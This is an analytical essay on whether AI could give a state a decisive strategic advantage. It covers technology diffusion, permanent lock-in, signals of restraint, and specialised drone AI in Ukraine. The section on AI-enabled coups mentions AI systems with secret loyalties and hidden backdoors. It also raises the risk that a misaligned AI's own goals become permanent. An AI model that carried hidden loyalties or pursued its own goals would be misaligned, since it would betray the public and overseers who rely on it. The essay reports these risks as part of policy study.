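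Their main example is electricity. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved very little energy. The gains came when they redesigned their plants so that every machine had its own motor.

Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, arrived only around the Second World War. Submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology, spread much faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet by 1913.

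Ding and Dafoe use Russia's experience with electricity to test what a country needs to benefit from a general-purpose technology. Before 1914, the Russian army trained scientists, sponsored research and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few skilled workers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans had access to Russian marching orders. The Germans took 100,000 Russian prisoners. Russia's submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists, were close to the British standard. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, though they acknowledge that one historical case can't prove it.

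They expect AI to bring profound change through many small improvements and more productive industry, and they reject the view that it will quickly even out the balance between strong and weak armed forces. If AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. They allow that such delays may be getting shorter.

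Ding extended the argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) reports Ding's view that nations rise more by adopting such technologies widely than by dominating a few leading industries. In the late 19th century Germany had celebrated chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its economy and pulled ahead. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely in American businesses. Ding made the same case again in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (December 2025).

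Ding and Davidson use "diffusion" to mean different things. In a 2025 interview with the think tank ECIPE, Ding defined it as the spread of a technology across its users, who for a general-purpose technology are practically all sectors of the economy. He is mainly concerned with spread inside a country, which makes that country stronger, while Davidson is concerned with spread to rivals, which erodes a lead. Measures to prevent spread to rivals can hinder spread at home. Ding criticises American policymakers for fixating on stopping inventions from leaking to China, and warns that turning away Chinese students would shrink the pool of engineers who could put AI to use in American industry.

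In Ding's history, the winners were the countries that trained the most engineers to apply the new technology, but AI might do that engineering itself. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding's reply to his reviewers doesn't address this question.

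If AI remains a tool that people have to learn, electricity is a good guide to how it will spread, and Davidson's accelerating growth will not happen. If AI can learn people's jobs, much of the delay that Ding describes could disappear, since an artificial electrician doesn't need 20 years of schooling. Resistance could still cause delay, though. The American captains who resisted radio had the equipment and could have hired the engineers, and a better machine would not have changed their minds.

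### Two meanings of "general"

Ding and Davidson use "general" for different properties. Davidson means what a machine can do, and Ding means how widely a society uses an invention. An AI as capable as any person would not be a general-purpose technology if its owner kept it in a bunker. (The abbreviation "GPT" adds to the confusion, since economists use it for general-purpose technologies and OpenAI for a type of language model.)

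The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* uses one name for both a kind of machine and the process of adopting it. The paper is an early 2025 memo to the US president from a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. It says that China and the United States are competing for leadership in AGI "as the next general purpose technology", after mechanisation, electrification and digitisation. It also treats "AGI" and "intelligentization" as two names for one thing. Ding and Dafoe use "intelligentization", from the Chinese *zhinenghua*, for the spread of AI through armed forces, just as "electrification" describes the spread of electricity.

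The confusion affects the memo's advice. If AGI is like electricity, the country that uses it most widely will benefit most. The Special Competitive Studies Project acknowledges that China is better organised for adoption, and counts 5G base stations and power generation among its strengths. Yet the memo's most prominent proposals suit a secret weapon. They include several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, an AGI computing cluster on a military base, and rules to stop AGI from spreading, like those for chemical and biological weapons.

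A country could follow both kinds of advice, with secret models for its army and ordinary ones for its factories. But the memo doesn't specify which of the two would bring the "dominance for the next century" it promises. The history of electricity doesn't support that promise, because many countries electrified and none gained a century of dominance from doing it first. A self-improving general intelligence might bring such dominance, but then electrification is the wrong comparison.

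The same slip occurs in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The interviewer compares AI with other general-purpose technologies and doubts that anyone "won the electricity race". Graylin replies by describing a common belief in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first will use it to improve itself. He defines AGI as intelligence equal to an average person's. His answer is reasonable, but it is about what a machine can do, and the question was about how a technology spreads.

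### Wealth against warheads

A country with a much larger economy than a nuclear-armed rival could not disarm it by economic size alone. Russia has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States, though its economy is less than a tenth of the size. Ding and Dafoe note that a strong nuclear force, unlike the full use of electricity, doesn't depend on a country's whole industrial base. The follower in the growth example could therefore keep its deterrent while its share of output fell to 1 percent, particularly since its output would still be rising.

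Wealth can buy weapons. Schneider and Hauser's (2023) interview with Ding, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, has a quotation in its headline that calls economic power "the most fungible and transferable currency". A country 128 times as rich as its rival could afford a vast number of missile interceptors and underwater sensors. But if its wealth is decisive because it can buy these, the claim is now about a disarming strike, and it needs evidence that the interceptors and sensors would work. Stokes's warning that AGI doesn't automatically convert to dominance applies to wealth too.

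Without such weapons, even 99 percent of world output would give at most what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, which does not meet the definition Davidson started from.

Other countries could also sabotage or attack the leader while it grew. Slowly losing market share would probably provoke a government less than the prospect of losing its deterrent, particularly if its own people were getting richer. But a government that understood the arithmetic in the table would know it had to act early, while the shares still looked unremarkable.

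In the *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* discussion, Davidson's critic made his forecast conditional on nobody attacking the leader or imposing a very strong blockade. He accepted that the leader would eventually have to turn its wealth into control of territory, or the rest of the world would catch up, but he thought it could do so. He argued that at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead would amount to a 50-year lead in military technology. That gap would be far larger than the one between the coalition and Iraq in 1991, but his estimate depends on armies also being able to build and field new weapons 100 times faster.

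The leader might avoid the problem by expanding into space, where nobody lives. According to Davidson, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy than any other country's. He isn't sure that a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of the solar system, since others would see what was at stake. If it could, its nuclear rivals would keep their land and warheads but become economically irrelevant. But for the first years, the leader's launch sites and most of its factories would still be on Earth, within range of its rivals' missiles.

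## Permanent lock-in: an advantage that rivals can never undo

Some writers on AI count an advantage as decisive only if it lasts. By that standard, Britain's lead from industrialising first was not decisive.

### How duration entered the definition

Bostrom defines a decisive advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination, but he does not specify how long it must last. Duration entered the discussion through the singleton, the single world authority that he thought such a lead might create. According to *What is lock in*, the physicist Jess Riedel used this idea in 2021 to define lock-in. Under that definition, an AGI singleton has locked in its values if they do not change over time.

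*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes duration part of the definition of decisive strategic advantage. The wording comes from forthcoming work by Coates, who says a state has the advantage if it can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. A state that could disarm every rival for only ten years would fail this test, as would a state with an unbeatable army that couldn't get its way in trade. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone will meet the standard, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and Coates thinks this unlikely.

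The paper does not always keep to this definition. It later considers rivals who believe that an American decisive strategic advantage "would only be temporary", though the definition rules out a temporary one. These rivals presumably expect a very large American military lead that ends when they catch up. The distinction matters because a government needs to know whether it faces a period of military weakness or the permanent loss of its independence.

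In the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, permanence results from the advantage but is not part of its definition. First, once AI systems do most AI research, the gap between the leader and everyone else "could only grow". The leader then uses its superiority to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, which makes its position permanent. Amadori and colleagues also quote a commercial version of the first step from an Anthropic investor presentation, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later generations. Nobody can check that prediction yet.

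The first step alone doesn't make a lead permanent. Like the follower in Davidson's growth example, a rival on the same curve would fall further and further behind in ability, but it would still reach every milestone a fixed time after the leader. If one of those milestones is a good way to hide submarines, the rival will get it too. And if progress slows as it approaches physical limits, the gap will shrink. Whether the lead is permanent therefore depends mostly on the second step, in which the leader stops the others.

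### Halting everyone else

The operational definition in pimpale's essay is that second step. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop. This is easier to check than world domination, because an observer could look at whether foreign laboratories had stopped without having to judge who was getting their way in every field.

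The argument for this definition is that an actor who can permanently halt its rivals' attacks and technological development will eventually come to dominate the world. The argument works only if the halt is permanent, but the definition doesn't mention permanence. A government that shut down every foreign AI laboratory for five years would meet the definition, even though its rivals could then start again, five years behind.

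A country with nuclear weapons could also refuse to stop. He therefore adds that the advantage must defeat at least one of the three conditions of retaliation: the victim's willingness to strike back, its ability to do so, and the harm its strike would cause. In practice, a leader that has to halt a nuclear power against its will would again need a disarming strike or something equally difficult.

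The exception is a halt that the others accept. Under this definition an enforceable treaty could confer a decisive strategic advantage. His example is a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together, with strong punishments for countries that break the rules. The collective leadership of the countries in charge would hold the advantage, and nobody need fire a shot, although he thinks that force would usually stand behind such an arrangement. (He also requires the ability to be "unilateral", which is an odd description of a treaty.)

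Most people who worry about decisive advantage are not thinking of a treaty organisation, and many would welcome one. The example also weakens the link between decisive advantage and general AI, because a coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips could try to impose such a treaty before anyone had built a general system.

The United States tried this in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its Baruch Plan proposed that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere, with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in 1949. The American government had a monopoly for four years but was unwilling, and perhaps unable, to impose the plan, so by this definition it never had a decisive strategic advantage.

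### Two kinds of lock-in

Texts often conflate the lock-in of a regime at home with the lock-in of a state's lead over other states. The LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways* moves directly from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage to using AI to stage a coup. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, one sentence of "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a state that reshapes world affairs on its own terms, and the next describes an "unshakable totalitarian regime."

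A government can be secure against domestic opponents but not foreign rivals, or the reverse. The Khmer Rouge crushed nearly all opposition in Cambodia after 1975, but the Vietnamese army drove them out in 1979. If a democracy had a lead in AI that no foreign state could close, its voters could still elect a president who gave the technology away.

Over a long enough period, however, either kind would probably need the other. The lead abroad ends if the state breaks up, as the Soviet Union did, or if a later government loses interest in keeping it. The regime at home ends if a stronger neighbour removes it. So for an advantage to last "indefinitely", as in Patell and Guest's definition, the state must stay superior to foreign rivals, and its own rulers, through every succession, must still want that superiority and be able to use it.

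Amadori and colleagues doubt that a country that won an AI race would be politically stable. They describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system quickly subverts every other political and military authority. An engineer might gain that control through a hidden backdoor. The state would keep its superiority over other countries, but different people would be in charge of it.

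Forethought's main work on the subject is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In the past, someone who wanted to seize a country needed many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside, and soldiers sometimes refused. AI could do the work of those people. Davidson and his colleagues warn that a leader could replace officials and troops with systems that obey him alone, that a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI, and that systems which appear to serve the public could have secret loyalties. They compare systems with secret loyalties to human spies, but a few compromised systems could produce an entire disloyal workforce. *Here Are The Pathways* recommends audits to look for such loyalties.

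A coup gives someone power but doesn't ensure that they keep it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how a regime might hold on to power. Forethought's list of Shulman's articles dates the paper to October 2022.

### How a regime could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that general AI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals, and to build institutions that competently pursue them, for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Finnveden and his co-authors don't say that this will happen.

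Past regimes ended because rulers died, heirs had different aims, officials disobeyed or enemies invaded. A written constitution outlasts its founders, but judges reinterpret it. An AI system with a very detailed record of the founders' aims could, without aging, apply those aims to cases the founders never imagined.

Digital storage makes the record itself almost incorruptible. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each piece of data, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year. At the end of the year, the computer compares the copies and corrects any that disagrees with the other two. This fails only if at least two copies have gone wrong, which happens about three times in a million. With more copies or more frequent checks, the risk falls further.

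The AI that interprets the record could also change as it learned, but the institution could compare it with a stored earlier version and restore that version if necessary. Loyal AI would handle enforcement, so a ruler would no longer depend on police officers who might change sides. The institution could still revise its methods as often as it liked, so it need not fail through rigidity.

The argument has two demanding conditions. First, the institution must begin with enough power to withstand every outside threat. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine this coming from an agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers, so *AGI and Lock-in* explains much more about how a dominant position could last than about how anyone would reach it. Second, AI must reliably pursue the goals its makers give it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Otherwise, the AI's own goals might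 become permanent.

### Which steps need general AI

| Step | What it would take | Does it need general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the population | Cameras, face recognition, software that searches messages | No |
| Governing without willing officials and officers | AI that can do nearly all of their jobs | Yes |
| Preserving the founders' goals | Error-corrected storage | No |
| Applying those goals to new cases | AI with broad judgement | Yes |
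| Halting foreign AI for a few years | Control of chips and the machines that make them | No |
| Halting foreign AI indefinitely | Constant inspection, backed by force | Probably |

Earlier dictatorships already had extensive surveillance, the capability that gets most of the attention. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers, and knew a great deal about the opposition. The government still fell, after the security forces in Leipzig declined to fire on a crowd of about 70,000. Better cameras would have made little difference, but armed robots might have helped the government survive. The robots could have been quite specialised, but the government would still have needed people to run the railways, the hospitals and the robots' repair shops. A regime that wanted to stop depending on its subjects altogether would need something close to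 general AI.

Chip controls could hold back foreign programmes without using any AI, as in Amodei's plan, but he thought this would work for only a few years. Even a perfect blockade would become harder to enforce as programmers found ways to get the same results from less hardware. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a system that took 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but to find every group of 100, in every country, for ever, they would need far more intrusive methods and probably millions of AI inspectors.

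The longer either kind of lock-in has to last, the stronger the case that it requires general AI. Specialised tools could plausibly protect a dictator or a technological lead for some years, but not indefinitely.

### Leaks, and the value of a short lead

Critics object, pimpale reports, that leads in AI erode through theft and copying. A supporter of the dominance doctrine can reply that the leader only has to keep its secrets until it has stopped everybody else. A one-year lead might become permanent if the leader used it to close foreign data centres, whereas even a ten-year lead would eventually disappear if it went unused. For each route to dominance, pimpale therefore proposes asking how long someone would have to control a superintelligence, and whether a rogue employee could succeed with only a few hours of control.

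This is a good reply to the objection about leaks, but a short lead would have to be enormous, because the leader must be able to shut down programmes that belong to nuclear powers. The leader would also have to keep policing foreign engineers afterwards, because they would remember what they had learned. After the Gulf War, the United Nations spent years on inspections and sanctions to suppress the weapons programmes of one defeated country.

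The reply also makes leaks more dangerous, because a leader that expects its secrets to get out has a reason to act quickly. On pimpale's account, anyone willing to use a decisive advantage has a strong incentive to use the first one that would work, since competitors may catch up during any delay. Rivals can follow the same reasoning and may attack before the leader is ready.

### What a leader could do to reassure its rivals

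Patell and Guest want to prevent that attack. They call it "trampling" when a country uses a decisive advantage to destroy another country's independence, and "restraint" when the United States decides not to do so even if its AI would make it easy. They think restraint would serve American interests, because a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won. They discuss the American government, although private companies build the AI, partly because foreign governments may not see much difference between the two. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

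Any leader would promise restraint, including one that planned to trample its rivals as soon as it could, so the promise alone is not believable. Patell and Guest adapt a signalling model from the political scientist James Fearon to show what makes a promise believable. In an example with invented numbers, each side would lose 10 in a war today, the rival would lose 50 if the leader later trampled it, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 by trampling. If the leader spends 30 on goodwill now, the rival learns nothing, because an aggressive leader would also spend 30 to gain 100 later. A penalty of 30 that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise is better designed but much too small, since the leader would still gain 70 by breaking it. The penalty has to be at least 100 to remove that gain.

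AI makes such a penalty hard to arrange for two reasons. First, a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Second, leaders are replaced, or change their minds when overwhelming power comes within reach, so a sincere promise from one president reveals little about what the next will do. This second problem is worse for a democracy, because a regime that had locked itself into power at home could offer more consistent intentions, though not necessarily better ones.

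Patell and Guest's more ordinary measures involve rules and institutions. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of caution, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. The wording of such laws would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which might not have covered an AI-run strike that took an afternoon with no soldiers present. Openness about secret weapons programmes could also backfire by alerting rivals that new weapons were coming.

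Other proposals would limit what the United States could physically do. Mechanisms in the chips could prevent AI from acquiring particular dangerous skills. However, they might take several years to develop, and an AI without those skills could still do general research that led to weapons. The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an attack or stop working when they cross a border. It could connect its military data centres to a switch that cuts their power if it strikes first. Each of these measures would have to resist deception by the owner as well as by the enemy, and rivals would have to be satisfied that no unrestricted weapons existed elsewhere.

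The most concrete idea is chip escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it abused its power, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its main target, which is harder than attacking the target alone. Patell and Guest also consider returning whatever is in escrow some years after the leading country reaches a certain level of AI, to give rivals time to catch up. Their definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires it to last indefinitely, so a leader that allowed this would be giving its advantage up.

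They conclude that if rivals were certain that the United States would gain the advantage and abuse it, reassuring them would be very hard and might take both a large political effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which rivals are unsure whether the United States would gain the advantage or abuse it. In the invented example, the rival should go to war only if it thinks the chance of trampling is above 20 percent, because 20 percent of 50 is 10. If a few modest measures lowered its estimate from 30 percent to 15, there would be no war, even though none of the measures would stop a determined aggressor.

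A complete guarantee would require AI that refused to help attack another country or to help build any successor that would. Patell and Guest think this extremely difficult, and warn that the same technique could fix malicious principles in place as easily as good ones. A regime would also need this technique to preserve its founders' goals in the way that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. A leader that proved it could bind all its future AI to respect its neighbours would therefore also show that it could bind that AI to other goals.

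## The claim that specialised AI matters more

Most of the writers discussed so far expect a decisive advantage to come from general AI or superintelligence. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, look instead at models small enough to run on a drone. They argue that a small specialised model can have more strategic effect than a far more powerful general one if it makes a loitering munition more likely to destroy its target. (A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles until it finds something to dive into.)

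Gupta and Reddie compare specialised AI with a general model "used for benign applications". This makes their claim easier to defend, because almost any working weapon matters more in war than a chatbot that answers customers' questions. They don't directly make the harder comparison, with a general model that designs weapons, although they do write that the most consequential military uses of AI are specialised ones such as target recognition.

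### What a limit on computing power misses

LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power its makers used. Gupta and Reddie trace this belief to research that found larger training runs produced predictably better models. Regulators also liked computing power because they could count it and inspect shipments of chips, whereas they could not inspect a programmer's intentions.

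President Biden's 2023 order on AI therefore set its reporting threshold at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although he was worried about dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American controls on chip exports are based on similar reasoning.

Gupta and Reddie offer three pieces of evidence that such rules miss the main danger. Ukraine's army uses models with a few million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. These models run on a chip roughly one fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a leading data-centre chip. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training software to pick out radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. And Chinese companies trained the models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that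 American export rules allowed.

Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 are large general models, so they show that chip controls don't fully work, but not that specialised AI matters more. The Zhousidun dataset shows that somebody wants to target destroyers, but not that any weapon has hit one. The argument therefore depends mostly on evidence from Ukraine.

The Ukrainian evidence comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A pilot steers a small first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera. Portable jammers cut the radio link within 200 or 300 metres of a valuable target. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target from farther away, and a small model on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the way without a radio link. CSIS reports that this raises the success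 rate from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. One company's guidance module costs $50 to $100, including the camera.

These figures need some caution. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with companies that make the equipment. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Reaching a tank is also easier than disabling it, and the guidance can't reliably find the tank's weakest point.

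Gupta and Reddie want the government to stop judging AI by its size and to test what it can do, such as whether it recognises targets while someone is jamming its sensors. Under their proposal, if a dangerous ability needed only mid-range chips, the government would tighten its export rules to match. But a rule strict enough to cover a $50 guidance module would also cover hobby drones and many household gadgets. They are probably right that rules based on size miss weapons that use such modules, but it is doubtful that any rule about chips could cover them.

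It would also be difficult to separate weapons from harmless tools by testing. Gupta and Reddie would exempt a crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining before it could find military targets. CSIS describes how the American drone company Skydio took software that its consumer drones had used to follow athletes and adapted it to recognise military equipment. Tegmark's proposal to allow controllable "tool AI" would not restrict these weapons much either, since commanders can control them.

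### A worked exchange ratio

Gupta and Reddie think the advantage goes to the side that can keep imposing unfavourable exchange ratios on its enemy. An exchange ratio compares the value of what a weapon destroys with the cost of destroying it. This idea of advantage is economic, but it has little to do with the size of a country's economy.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a $1,000 drone has a one in five chance of disabling a $2 million armoured vehicle. The attacker then uses five drones per disabled vehicle on average, so the vehicle costs 400 times as much as the drones used against it. Suppose a $100 guidance module raises each drone's chance to one in two, and better enemy defences then lower it to one in four.

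| | No guidance | With guidance | With guidance, after the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one drone | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Chance of disabling the vehicle | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Drones used per vehicle disabled | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cost per vehicle disabled | $5,000 | $2,200 | $4,400 |
| Exchange ratio | 400 to 1 | 909 to 1 | 455 to 1 |

The module saves money if it raises the chance of success from 20 percent to above 22. But the attacker saves only $280,000 across 100 vehicles, about a seventh of the price of one vehicle. The larger benefit is that the attacker's pilots fly 200 missions instead of 500, which matters to an army short of trained pilots.

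The exchange ratio can therefore be a poor guide to what an army should buy. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, estimates that against a well-defended enemy a €1,000 FPV drone disables an armoured vehicle 19 percent of the time and a €35,000 loitering munition 47 percent. The drone costs about one-fourteenth as much per vehicle disabled. But to be fairly sure of stopping 450 vehicles, a force would need about 3,200 drones or 1,000 munitions. Marines on a remote island might choose the expensive weapon because they would have less to carry. These estimates come from interviews and combat footage, not controlled tests.

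In the same model, the FPV drone succeeds 50 percent of the time against an enemy without such defences. An enemy can cut that to 19 percent with jammers, metal screens and soldiers with shotguns, a drop as large as many of the gains that clever software might bring.

Gupta and Reddie think the United States has the most to fear, because its forces depend on aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and other very expensive equipment. An adversary could exploit that weakness with good enough AI, without matching American computing power. But an FPV drone with a range of 20 or 30 kilometres can't reach a carrier far out at sea. The attacker would have to put its small model on a long-range missile, which costs far more, so the cost ratio between target and weapon would be less lopsided than it is for tanks.

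Both sides can also have favourable exchange ratios at the same time. In Ukraine, both armies have used thousands of FPV drones a day, and the front has been largely static because vehicles have so much trouble advancing. Cheap weapons can therefore stop either side from winning.

### Danzig's case against waiting

Danzig (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, urges officials to prepare for what AI can already do to software, and draws ten broader propositions about AI from this case. He calls AI "spiky" because it improves quickly at some things and slowly at others, and he expects AGI to arrive just as unevenly. In a July 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he complained that officials excuse their passivity by saying that AGI will change everything. He thinks AGI won't transform everything by itself, since its effect will depend on how well institutions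 absorb it.

He compares this attitude to that of people early in the nuclear age who thought atomic weapons made strong conventional forces unnecessary. Countries still needed ordinary forces for smaller conflicts. But the comparison doesn't show that the hoped-for weapon is unimportant, since nuclear weapons did change what the great powers could do to each other.

Danzig likens the change from AI to Europe's move from feudalism to capitalism, which took about two centuries, and thinks AI's effects may arrive in less than a decade. He doesn't share Gupta and Reddie's preference for specialised systems. A general model can be especially strong in one skill, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was in hacking. He advises building expertise and working relations with the leading AI companies now, which would also help a government that later had to deal with AGI.

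### Whether adoption matters more than the model

A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief goes further than Danzig. It puts the best openly available Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones and calls this gap "effectively meaningless" for the military, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at a cybersecurity company, told the site that once models are "good enough", the advantage depends on how quickly an army can deploy them and connect them to its command systems.

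If country A gets a new model six months before country B, but A takes four years to bring it into service and B takes three, B will have it in service six months before A. With a two-year lead, A would be first by a year. Faster adoption therefore outweighs a better model only when the lead in models is shorter than the difference in adoption times. Aschenbrenner expects models only a few months apart to differ greatly in ability, and an army might not consider the older one good enough.

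Some military uses of AI also don't take years to adopt. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to operate a guided drone in half an hour to a day. An intelligence agency that already employs hackers could use a better hacking model almost at once. The long delays affect systems that many units must share and trust.

Faster adoption at home resembles what Ding calls diffusion, and Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reports that two analysts advise the United States to emphasise practical uses. But adoption alone doesn't make a country powerful. The Cipher Brief cites a Stanford index in which 28 percent of Americans use AI, compared with 61 percent of people in Singapore, and Singapore isn't a greater military power than the United States.

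The Pentagon has adopted the idea in its own vocabulary. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes a January 2026 memo that directs officials to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables" and states that "speed wins". Here "decisive" describes what settles a race and doesn't specify what the winner could do to the loser.

For now, small models are better suited to use in the field. The Cipher Brief points out that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so soldiers could lose access if an enemy cut the connection. Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* predicts that language models will eventually run on the drones themselves and direct the narrow programs that handle vision and flight. If that happened, a poor country might no longer be able to build the best drones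 with a $50 module.

General models may also help most with the work that comes before a strike. Anthropic tests whether its models can do the early stages of intelligence targeting, such as working out where a person is from scattered data. This work has been expensive because it takes many hours of skilled searching. A model trained only to recognise tanks would not help with it.

### When the disagreement would be real

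Gupta and Reddie use "decisive advantage" to mean battlefield superiority, or a way to deny it to a richer enemy. Danzig means a temporary lead in cyberspace. Aschenbrenner, and Hendrycks and colleagues, are chiefly concerned with disarming a nuclear power, and the dominance doctrine adds permanent lock-in. All of them could be right, because a country could lose a thousand tanks to cheap drones and still have all its missile submarines.

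The same person can hold both views. Eric Schmidt co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", but according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, he also wrote a newspaper article with Selina Xu arguing that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI. Danzig's doubts about a sudden transformation apply much more strongly to a system that only automates economically useful thinking than to a new form of superintelligent life. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds that "AGI" is currently used for both.

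Mitre and Danzig come closer to a real dispute over cyberspace, since Mitre ties his wonder weapon to AGI and Danzig doesn't think a first-mover advantage requires it. Mitre would have to show that the ability will arrive suddenly and in one country, and Danzig that defenders could repair their software before the leader had done lasting damage.

The wider dispute is real only if both sides mean the same kind of advantage over the same adversary in the same period. They might ask whether a two-year American lead in general AI would let the United States win a conventional war with China over Taiwan before 2032. Those who think general AI is decisive would have to show that American forces could turn the lead into working weapons or better plans in time, and that these would defeat large numbers of cheap Chinese drones with specialised guidance. Gupta and Reddie would have to show that the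 drones would keep working while American AI designed new defences against them, and that destroying expensive equipment cheaply would be enough to stop the American forces. Advocates of rapid adoption would have to show that China could bring AI into service at least two years faster than the United States.

A shorter period would favour Gupta and Reddie's argument, since drones with specialised guidance already exist. A longer one would favour those who expect more from general AI, as long as the lead lasted. Russia's progress suggests that a lead in drones can shrink quickly. The 2025 CSIS study found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, but a later CSIS podcast, *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, discusses Bondar's finding that Russia has probably used one in combat.

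The two sides could also ask which kind of AI it would take to disarm Russia. Gupta and Reddie include the American nuclear arsenal among the expensive forces that cheaper weapons might threaten, but they give no example of such an attack. The closest case is Ukraine's operation of June 2025, when small drones launched from trucks inside Russia destroyed several nuclear-capable bombers. Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines. Gupta and Reddie's side would have to show that specialised AI could destroy those as well, and the other side would have to show that only general AI could.

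The disagreement would mostly disappear if general AI became the best way to make specialised AI. Ukrainian engineers already retrain their drones' small models repeatedly as the Russians change their decoys and camouflage. A general system might do that work overnight for every type of drone at once. The army with the better general AI would then have better drones, even though the drones would still run small models on cheap chips.

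## Where the texts draw the line between general and narrow AI

Most claims about decisive advantage concern AI systems that fall between the guidance program on a Ukrainian drone, which is clearly narrow, and a machine that could outthink all of humanity, which would clearly be general. Writers disagree about which systems in that range count as general.

### The definitions side by side

The definitions differ in how many kinds of task the AI must do, how well it must do them, how long it must work without supervision, and whether physical work counts.

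| Writer and term | Breadth of tasks | Level of performance | Working alone | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission, "AGI" | All cognitive domains | At least human level, and also above the sharpest minds | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Aschenbrenner, "AGI" | Whatever a remote worker does | The smartest humans | Implied | Left out; robots come later |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, "superintelligence" | Nearly all cognitive tasks | Far better than people | Not mentioned | Left out |
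| Mitre and Predd of RAND, "AGI" | A wide variety of tasks | Human or superhuman | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Frelinger and Mueller of RAND, "AGI" | A fairly wide range of functions | Human or better | Improves itself with little help | Not mentioned |
| Stokes of CNAS, "AGI" | A wide variety of tasks | Human | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Amodei, "powerful AI" | Most relevant fields | Above a Nobel Prize winner | For days or weeks | Has no body, but can control robots |
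| METR, "AGI" | The vast majority of non-physical work | Expert | On projects of several months | Left out |

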